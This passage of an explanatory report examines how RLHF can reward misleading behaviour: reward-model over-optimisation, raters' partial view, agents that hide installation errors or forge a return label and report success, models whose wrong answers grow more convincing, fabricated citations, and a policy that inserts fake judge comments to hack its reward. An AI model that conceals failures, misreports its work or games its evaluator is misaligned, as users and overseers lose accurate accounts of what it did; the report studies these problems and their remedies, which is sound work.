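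All of these values are illustrative. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and the size of any shift is unknown. Psychological strain is well documented among content moderators and people who label harmful text, but much less so among people who compare chatbot replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this and present the idea as something to test. The three-day retest shows that a person's choices vary, but not that strain pushes them in any one direction.

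An auditor with a company's internal records could test whether raters favor validating replies more as they see more distressing material, and whether raters on the same project shift together. Outsiders could compare how public models reply to distressed and neutral prompts. If the hypothesis is right, extra validation should appear mainly on the distressed prompts, whereas training for general warmth should raise it everywhere. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the rater records, because a company may have deliberately made its model gentler with distressed users, but outsiders seldom have those records.

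### The reward model as an automatic check

In best-of-n filtering, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Bai and colleagues did this while still collecting ratings, usually with n set to 16. More than 50,000 of their comparisons involved answers that an earlier reward model had selected this way. Filtering raised the quality of the answers raters saw, but if the reward model undervalued some kind of good answer, raters had little chance to correct the error.

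Developers also use scores to evaluate models. Ouyang and colleagues used reward model scores to choose which version of their supervised model to keep and to decide a contest between two researchers over the best prefix for GPT-3. Researchers can also use best-of-n to examine the reward model itself, as Sharma and colleagues did with answers that might disempower users.

Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy by giving it pairs of answers in which the better one is already established. The best models that Wang and colleagues trained scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, and 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests models that act as judges. These scores, published in May 2025, were about ten points higher than those of earlier reward models. The models still picked the worse answer in about one in six pairs on RM-Bench and one in four on JudgeBench. An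 older benchmark, RewardBench, had become too easy, with leading models scoring above 95%. Some of its pairs also contained clues to the better answer, such as a particular format for the preferred answers to mathematics problems.

It is also hard to tell from an average which mistakes a reward model makes. Anthropic's 2022 reward model scored 86% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but its three most confident mistakes were all failures of honesty. In the worst one, someone asked how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant said it didn't know. The other reply was fluent but wrongly put the total number of electors at 270. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reward model scored the fluent reply much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies by hand, so they were unlike the model-written text on which the reward model had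 trained.

### Over-optimisation

Training pushes a policy towards unfamiliar text of this kind. Both best-of-n and reinforcement learning search for high-scoring answers, and a long enough search will find some that the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the reward model from InstructGPT as a stand-in for people. The stand-in labelled pairs of answers, and other, mostly much smaller, reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then selected answers using the new reward models and looked at how the stand-in scored them. For best-of-n, the stand-in's score followed the formula

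R(d) = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. A large a means that selection brings quick gains, and a large b means that those gains soon erode.

The slope of this curve is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 32, this is 3.47 − 0.97, or about 2.5 nats (the unit for divergence in natural logarithms), so d, its square root, is about 1.58. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration.

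| Answers drawn (n) | Divergence (nats) | d | Stand-in's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing among 32 answers gives nearly all the benefit, but choosing among 60,000 loses a third of it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the larger experiment checked a real prediction.

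Random error in the reward model would not by itself make true quality fall. If true quality and the error were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, quality would rise by half a point, on average, for every extra point of score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the search then finds answers that are much longer than people want.

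The penalty for drifting from the starting model during reinforcement learning is supposed to prevent this. In these experiments it had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve the stand-in's score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

More ratings help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

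√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings little benefit and risks doing damage. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence. The researchers tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, choosing among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, that 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people here too, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

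By 2025, researchers had proposed ways to reduce over-optimisation. One is to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that an answer has to score well on more than one of them. Another is to mark down answers whose scores are uncertain. Both can help, but reward models trained on the same ratings may all learn the same mistake.

Developers can also collect fresh ratings as the policy changes, as Bai and colleagues did every week. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds with a new reward model for each improves the final result by an amount proportional to log k. New ratings correct the reward model when it overrates answers that people dislike. In these experiments, the stand-in for human raters was right by definition, but real raters can be wrong. Gao and colleagues note that their method leaves out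 cases where people choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. Fresh ratings from the same people would teach the reward model to prefer such answers more reliably.

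## Harm the rater cannot see

*Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a simulated robot hand trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters knew what grasping looks like, but they judged the robot from video clips and couldn't see the gap between hand and ball from that angle. OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

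A modern AI assistant can spend an hour reading web pages, running commands and changing files, then write a three-line report that may be all the rater reads. Researchers call this partial observability, meaning that the rater sees only part of what the model did or caused. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives ChatGPT's web browsing as an example. Users could rate its answers without seeing the online content that the model saw, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on their feedback.

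### How good a run looks

Lang and colleagues modeled this situation mathematically. In their model, a run is a sequence of states, such as "drivers installed" followed by "second installation failed". Each state earns a reward, and the rewards along a run add up to its return, G, which represents the run's true value. The policy has access to every state, but the rater sees only observations, such as lines in a log, and different states may produce the same observation.

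The rater's belief about what happened is B(s′ | o), the probability the rater gives to run s′ after seeing observations o. The rater compares two runs by their expected returns under this belief and chooses between them according to the same sigmoid formula that links scores to choices in ordinary RLHF.

Standard RLHF takes no account of these beliefs. It treats each choice as a judgement of the run itself, so with unlimited comparisons it learns

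G_obs(s) = the sum over all runs s′ of B(s′ | o) · G(s′),

where o is what the rater sees of run s. This is how good the run looks, or the approval it earns from someone with that view. Any two runs that look the same to the rater get the same G_obs, even if one succeeded and the other failed.

### Hiding a failed installation

In the main examples from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant can add a short instruction to its command that discards any error messages before they reach the log. The numbers below illustrate this setting but do not come from the paper.

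Suppose the installer prints nothing when it succeeds and an error message when it fails. A success is worth 5, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a failure with the error hidden is worth −2, because the user will then rely on software that isn't installed. A rater who sees a log with no error thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation succeeded, so they value the outcome at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 3.6.

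| What happened | What the rater sees | True value | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Silent log | 5 | 3.6 |
| Failure, error visible | Error message | −1 | −1 |
| Failure, error hidden | Silent log | −2 | 3.6 |

When an installation fails, hiding the error raises the rater's approval from −1 to 3.6 and lowers true value from −1 to −2, so RLHF rewards the assistant for hiding it. Silence usually means success with this installer, and the rater has allowed for some chance of a hidden error, so the rating isn't an obvious mistake.

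Making the rater more suspicious helps only if the suspicion is strong. If the rater assigns probability q to success when the log is silent, a silent log is worth 5q − 2(1 − q), or 7q − 2. This falls below −1 only when q is less than 1/7. The assistant therefore gains by concealing a failure unless the rater believes that at least six in seven silent logs follow a failure.

A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would not have this problem. If half of all installations succeeded and the rater knew that the assistant always suppressed errors, the rater would take a silent log to mean a 50% chance of success and value it at 1.5, the true average for that policy. Lang and colleagues prove that this holds generally for a rater who knows the policy and the environment and reasons perfectly, but they call the assumption unrealistic. Developers collect ratings partly because they don't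 already know how the policy behaves.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A run's overestimation error is how much better it looks to the rater than it is, or zero if it looks no better. Its underestimation error is how much worse it looks than it is, or zero if it looks no worse. A policy's two errors are the averages of these over all the runs it produces. When half of installations succeed and q is 80%, the two ways of logging compare as follows.

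| Policy | True value | Approval | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave errors visible | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hide errors | 1.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy, here the one with the highest true value. In one of them, deceptive inflation, the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and also earns more approval. Hiding errors is an example. The word "deceptive" refers to the false beliefs that the policy systematically produces in pursuit of approval, whether or not it intends to deceive.

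Overjustification means that the policy has a lower underestimation error but also less true value, because it gives up too much to inform the rater. The paper compares it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

The installation example can produce overjustification too. Suppose the assistant can also switch on a long, detailed log that shows both successes and failures, but users dislike the clutter, so a success with this log is worth 4 instead of 5. A very suspicious rater, with q at 10%, values a silent log at −1.3. The assistant then earns the most approval with the detailed log, which averages 1.5, although ordinary logging has a true value of 2.0. No level of suspicion leads RLHF to ordinary logging here, because hiding errors earns more approval whenever the rater values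 a silent log above −1, and detailed logging earns more whenever the rater values a silent log below 4.

Their central theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. RLHF would choose the policy that looks best. If that policy is not truly best, and a truly best policy does not look best, then the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the truly best one.

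The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

approval − true value = overestimation − underestimation.

In the table, approval minus true value (3.6 − 1.5) equals overestimation minus underestimation (2.8 − 0.7), since both are 2.1. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises approval and lowers true value, so the first difference grows. The second must grow with it, which requires overestimation to rise, underestimation to fall, or both. A rise in overestimation together with higher approval is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with lower true value is called overjustification.

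The theorem doesn't show how large the loss will be, and it doesn't apply when the best policy also looks best. Lang and colleagues give one example in which RLHF picks the best policy even though it looks better than it is, and another in which RLHF picks a poor policy that looks worse than it is. They assume unlimited comparisons, perfect optimisation and a rater who follows the sigmoid formula. They consider their model of the rater optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. The conclusion also applies to direct preference optimisation, because that method fits the same choices.

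In the paper's own version of the installation example, the assistant installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. A successful CUDA installation always leaves a message, so if there is no message, the assistant either never tried or hid a failure. A failure loses 5 points, and hiding it loses a further r. Hiding a failure gets a better rating than showing it as long as the rater puts the probability of a cover-up below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% when r is 1.

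If the CUDA installation has less than a one in three chance of working, the assistant should install the drivers and stop. In this example, RLHF never produces that policy as long as the installation has some chance of success. Instead, the assistant tries the installation, either hiding any failure from a trusting rater or working openly with a suspicious one, mainly to prove that it isn't hiding anything.

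### Correcting for what the rater believes

Standard RLHF goes wrong here partly because it ignores the rater's beliefs, so Lang and colleagues ask how much a developer could recover by taking them into account. Even a developer who knows the beliefs exactly may be unable to tell what the rater values. Say the developer knows that a silent log means an 80% chance of success to the rater, and infers from the comparisons that the rater values it at 3.6, with a visible failure fixed at −1 as the reference point. If a is the value of a success and b the value of a hidden failure, then

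0.8a + 0.2b = 3.6.

The true values, 5 and −2, satisfy this equation, but so do 2 and 10. A policy trained on the wrong pair would favor failures the rater cannot see, and more comparisons of the same kind would not expose the mistake.

The paper defines the "ambiguity" as the set of changes to the return that would leave all the rater's choices unchanged. This set is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where ker **B** contains the changes that cancel out when the rater averages over possible runs, and im **Γ** contains those that can come from assigning a reward to each state. If only zero belongs to both, feedback determines the return up to a constant, which does not affect which policy is best. Otherwise, the ambiguity may be large enough to permit arbitrarily high regret, the true value lost by not following the best policy.

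Sometimes the ambiguity disappears because the rater sees parts of a hidden run in other runs. In another of the paper's examples, the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a numerical package whose installer is silent when it succeeds. The rater can't distinguish a quiet success from a decision to stop after Python. But the states involved in stopping also occur in runs that the rater sees clearly, so the value of stopping can be learned from those. The value of a quiet success then follows from the average over the two possibilities. In the CUDA example the ambiguity remains, because a successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. A learner could assign an enormous reward to success with errors suppressed and remain consistent with all the rater's choices.

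Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated rater on four versions of the two examples. Standard RLHF chose a wrong policy in all four. RLHF modified to account for the rater's beliefs chose the best policy in three, but in the fourth, ambiguity remained and it still chose a policy that hid errors. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted ambiguity there too. The simulations had only a handful of states and no language model, so they support the mathematics but can't be used to estimate how often real assistants hide failures.

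Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the proposal somewhat more realistic. Nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of states, so they assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. A developer who knew that the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball could credit the rater's approval to real grasping and not to hovering in front of the camera.

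They prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs across different observations are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. In the installation example, suppose some logs also contain a warning about disk space. After such a warning, the rater thinks silence has only a 50% chance of meaning success, and values it at 1.5. This gives a second equation, 0.5a + 0.5b = 1.5, and only a = 5 and b = −2 satisfy both equations.

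The developer's estimate of the rater's beliefs can be slightly off. If the developer thought the 80% was 75%, the two equations would give 5.7 and −2.7, which are wrong but still in a sensible order. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. The errors grow if the rater's beliefs are nearly the same in different situations.

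In practice, the rater's beliefs are hard to find out. They differ from person to person, and nobody has a list of the features people use. Lang and Forré suggest adapting a large pretrained model to represent these beliefs, because its internal features may include the rater's. The model would not have to match the rater's beliefs exactly, as long as it could represent every set of values and ratings compatible with those beliefs. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper contains no experiments.

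### Agents that report on their own work

Lang and colleagues' theory assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment, so it leaves out the possibility that the AI itself tells the rater what happened. Agents now do this routinely, which gives them more control over what a user sees than an assistant has when it can only suppress a log message.

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as a broken tool or a missing file. They counted a run as deceptive if the agent's final report overstated its success. When the file-reading tools were broken, Kimi K2 gave an answer without reporting the failure in 97.5% of cases. The lowest rate on this task was 27.5%, for GPT-4.1. Some agents that could not download a document wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and reported success.

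Many, but not all, newer models do much better. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 variants of everyday tasks involving email, shopping and payments. Each variant put the agent under pressure, for example through a corrupted file, a limit on searches or a notice from someone in authority. A language model then compared the agent's reports with the record of what the agent had observed and done.

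| Model | Runs judged deceptive |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.7% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8% |

In one task, a user asked the agent to return a cabinet and forward the return-label email to a friend, but the attached label was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for completing the task. If a developer had used that score as a reward, training would have favoured faking the label. Until the friend tried to print the label, a user who saw only the two reports would probably have preferred the second agent's too.

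An agent may also give a false report because it was itself misled. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke tools in 2,100 runs with four models. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of runs ended with the agent stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. Across types of failure, the rate was highest when a tool returned plausible but incomplete data (38%, compared with 15% when the system denied access to a file). In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agent seems not to have noticed the missing rows, and a rater who saw only the total would be no more likely to notice.

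The way a tool failed made an even larger difference in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026). When a tool returned an explicit error, the main model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported it honestly every time under a prompt typical of real products. When the tool indicated success but had blacked out the value, 45% of responses either stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding it. These results seem to conflict with those of Guo and colleagues, whose agents often concealed failures after receiving error messages, but the tasks were different. Guo and colleagues' agents had longer tasks and could often guess a plausible answer, and strict output formats made concealment more common. In the tests by Sethi and colleagues, the agent needed one exact value from a fictional internal system and had no other way to get it.

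All these experiments tested finished models, so they cannot show that RLHF caused the false reports. To test that, researchers would need to train the same model twice, once with raters who see the whole run and once with raters who see only the report. The closest evidence comes from smaller training experiments that Lang and Forré describe. In one, a simulated overseer could not tell whether a policy had reached the good target, a diamond, or the bad one, a ghost, and the policy learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model made an unfinished checklist appear complete by altering a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge.

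### Showing raters more

The most direct remedy is to show the rater what was hidden, as OpenAI did with the robot hand. For an agent, this means showing the commands it ran and what its tools returned, as well as its report. Kaynar and colleagues found that such records help most when someone checks particular claims against them. They added a second, stronger language model to supervise the agent, along with code that searched the tool outputs for the figures the agent stated. Fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version only asked a language model whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

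Developers can also make the agent reveal its failures, which takes less work than having people read everything. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt that required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before answering, and dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), Zhu, Xie and colleagues tested increasingly strict policies on the evidence an agent needs before making a claim, and the rate of fabricated details fell from 28.3% to 14.3% and then to 0.8%. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents using computer-aided design software claimed to have finished 153 of 156 attempts, and 22 of the attempts were silent failures. When the agents had to measure the result before claiming success, silent failures fell to 5.

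These are large improvements from simple changes, but they may not carry over to harder tasks. Guo and colleagues also tried to reduce deception through the prompt, with only limited success. The agent also writes its own status flag. The flag was accurate more than 99% of the time in the tests by Sethi and colleagues, but nobody had trained the model to earn approval through it. If raters began to reward answers marked as successful, training might make the flag less reliable.

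Longer records can also mislead raters. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished. On one set of everyday computer tasks, these false reports made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signalled completion. Judges tended to treat longer, more complicated sequences of actions as evidence of success. An agent trained on such judgements could gain approval by taking more steps, whether or not they achieved anything, much as an overjustifying assistant adds clutter.

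Since full inspection takes time, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few ratings based on complete information with many based on partial information. In the installation example, a few would not be enough. Suppose the rater sees everything in a fraction f of runs and gives a discovered cover-up its true value of −2. If training simply averages the ratings, a hidden failure receives 3.6 − 5.6f on average, and training favors hiding unless f exceeds 82%. Rating discovered cover-ups much more harshly, at −50, would lower that threshold to about 9%, provided the inspectors reliably found the hidden errors and did not mistake honest runs for cover-ups. Even complete records would omit consequences that had not yet happened when the rater looked.

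Lang and colleagues also suggest that raters question the model about what it did. A truthful answer would give the rater much of the missing information without hours of reading. But they also say that getting a model to report the information it has is an unsolved problem, and an agent that has just reported sending a printable label may well repeat that when asked.

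## Errors the rater sees but does not recognise

Complete records don't help a rater who lacks the time or skill to judge them. A reviewer given ten minutes to check a long program can see all of its code, but may still miss a bug and approve the program. If training rewards that approval, the model may learn to write programs whose bugs take more than ten minutes to find.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by comparing how accurately people judged the outputs of models before and after RLHF. Other researchers often cite the results, but a later review found serious problems with part of the experiment.

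### Approval rises and correctness does not

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks whose answers they could check. In the question-answering task, Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the programming task, DeepSeek Coder wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average. Both models had about 7 billion parameters.

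The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One came from a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages, and the other from a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, close to the 0.63 between human raters.

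Then 35 evaluators from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The Upwork evaluators had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage, but reading it all at an ordinary pace would take about a quarter of an hour, so they had to skim. Those judging programs had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew which version of the model had produced an output.

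| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that people judge to be right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of problems. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance and were wrong 58.5% of the time.

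The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless. The result also did not come from a few gullible people, since error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward.

### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before RLHF, the models often defended wrong answers badly. One argument began by supporting answer A and then gave reasons for B, and the evaluator noticed. After RLHF, the arguments kept to one answer and supported it with evidence that looked stronger, some of it invented. The trained model chose the wrong answer to a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals and backed it with made-up statistics. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason.

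Training also made wrong programs harder for evaluators to catch. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some of the trained model's passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's own tests. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, with fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

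Training can lead raters to approve a larger share of wrong answers even if the model has no intention to mislead. Suppose that when the model can't solve a problem, it writes a clumsy wrong answer half the time and a polished one the other half. Raters approve 10% of the clumsy answers and 60% of the polished ones, so the false approval rate is 35%. If the score equals the chance of approval and β is 0.2, the difference of 0.5 between the two scores means that training multiplies the odds of a polished answer by about 12. Polished answers then make up 92% of the wrong ones, and the false approval rate rises to 56%, although the model solves no more problems than before.

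Raters also approve perhaps 80% of correct answers, so training should favour being right as well, but only if the model can work out the correct answer and the reward depends on whether it does.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of anyone's opinion of the output. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger, and the probe detected those flaws with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance. On the model trained with RLHF, it did no better than chance. A model that has only learned a persuasive style may not internally represent its answer as wrong, so a probe would have nothing to detect.

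### Problems with the question-answering experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to determine the answer for 88.6% of the training examples. The reward models received none of the passage, so they couldn't check an argument against it. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission.

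The model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model could not identify it, but training could still make the arguments sound better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

They then corrected the setup for the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training; in the original experiment, it stayed around 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose. The model failed to learn the task because part of the text was missing. The choice of model or prompt seems to have affected whether training reduced accuracy.

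Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three rewards and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their model was right 72% of the time, but its wrong answers might still have been more convincing than before, and nobody has measured whether they were.

Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were deliberate, because real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes, and that many companies also have to truncate text. This is a fair defence of the reward model, since hurried raters are common. The defence is weaker for the policy, because few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. The question-answering figures are therefore good evidence of what RLHF can do when the reward has little connection to the truth, but they don't reliably show how large the effect is in ordinary training.

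The programming result holds up better. The code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. A more serious reservation is that the reward involved no human judgement, and a model rewarded for passing two easy tests will become good at passing easy tests. The result still matters for RLHF because the human evaluators also relied on easy tests.

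Another experiment in the original paper supports the claim that a flawed reward was to blame. Wen and colleagues trained the same models with a correct reward, given only for right answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and the false approval rate rose far less than with the flawed rewards. On the question-answering task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. The comparison used 160 of the original 250 problems for each task. This method can't be used for tasks such as legal advice or research plans, where no program can compute a correct reward.

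The short time limits probably made the false approval rates higher than careful experts would have produced. The limits are more realistic for ordinary feedback, since Wen and colleagues note that much of it comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on a judgement. The effect of using small models is harder to guess, because a larger model would find more correct answers but would also make its wrong ones more convincing.

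In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested 12 versions of open-weight models from different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% for pretrained models and 56.7% after post-training. A simple preference model that considered only surface features of the citations favoured the post-trained answers 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it didn't. Post-trained models may just be better at following a request for sources, so the study can't show that rewards caused the fabrication.

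### AI critics

If raters miss errors because they lack time or skill, developers can try giving them an AI critic, a language model that points out faults in another model's output. The rater checks the alleged faults before judging the output. A critique can save a lot of time, because confirming that a program fails on an empty list, for example, is much quicker than discovering it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics using weaker language models in place of human raters. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the weaker model read only the stronger model's defence of its own solution.

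On three of five pairs of models, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Adding rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference. On the other two pairs, the critic didn't help. It was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked solutions itself much less often once it had a critique to read.

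McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had earlier used RLHF to train a critic model to help human raters check code. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that trainers preferred this critic's comments to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring bugs, partly because it invented fewer problems. It still invented some, and developers had to balance finding more bugs against raising more false alarms. A critic trained on people's approval could also learn to be convincing but wrong, for the same reasons as any other model trained that way.

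### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Each side can point out mistakes in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on people without expertise in the subject. Each participant chose between two claims about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a condition meant to imitate ordinary RLHF, a single copy argued for one claim, which was false in half the sessions. Accuracy in this condition went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance.

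The improvement is real but modest. An accuracy of 57.6% is not far above a coin toss, and the debate group had more room to improve because it began about ten points lower than the other group. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a smaller gain from a higher baseline, with people's accuracy rising from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read debates about COVID-19 claims.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. In one test by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

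### Replacing the rater with AI feedback

Using a language model as the judge removes the time limit, since the model can read everything, but the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

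Accuracy on new problems reached 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge, and 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's own reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy could solve many of the problems, and the judge saw the whole question and solution, so the experiment avoids the main flaw in the question-answering study. It suggests that training can first improve a model and later make its wrong answers more convincing, at least when an AI model does the judging.

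Kenton and colleagues then added a critic. The same policy took turns as solver and critic, and the judge read both the solution and the critique. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level for much longer than without the critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

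The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited their length, testing limits of up to 150 words. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic often made up quotations from the solution, and the judge tended to accept them. The solver's accuracy could still improve under these conditions, but a human rater who relied on such critiques would often be reading quotations that were not in the solution.

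### When the helper has the same blind spot

An assistant is most useful when it catches errors the rater would have missed, but it does harm when it persuades the rater to accept an error the rater would otherwise have caught. Average accuracy can hide this harm, because the assistant's help on other cases may offset it.

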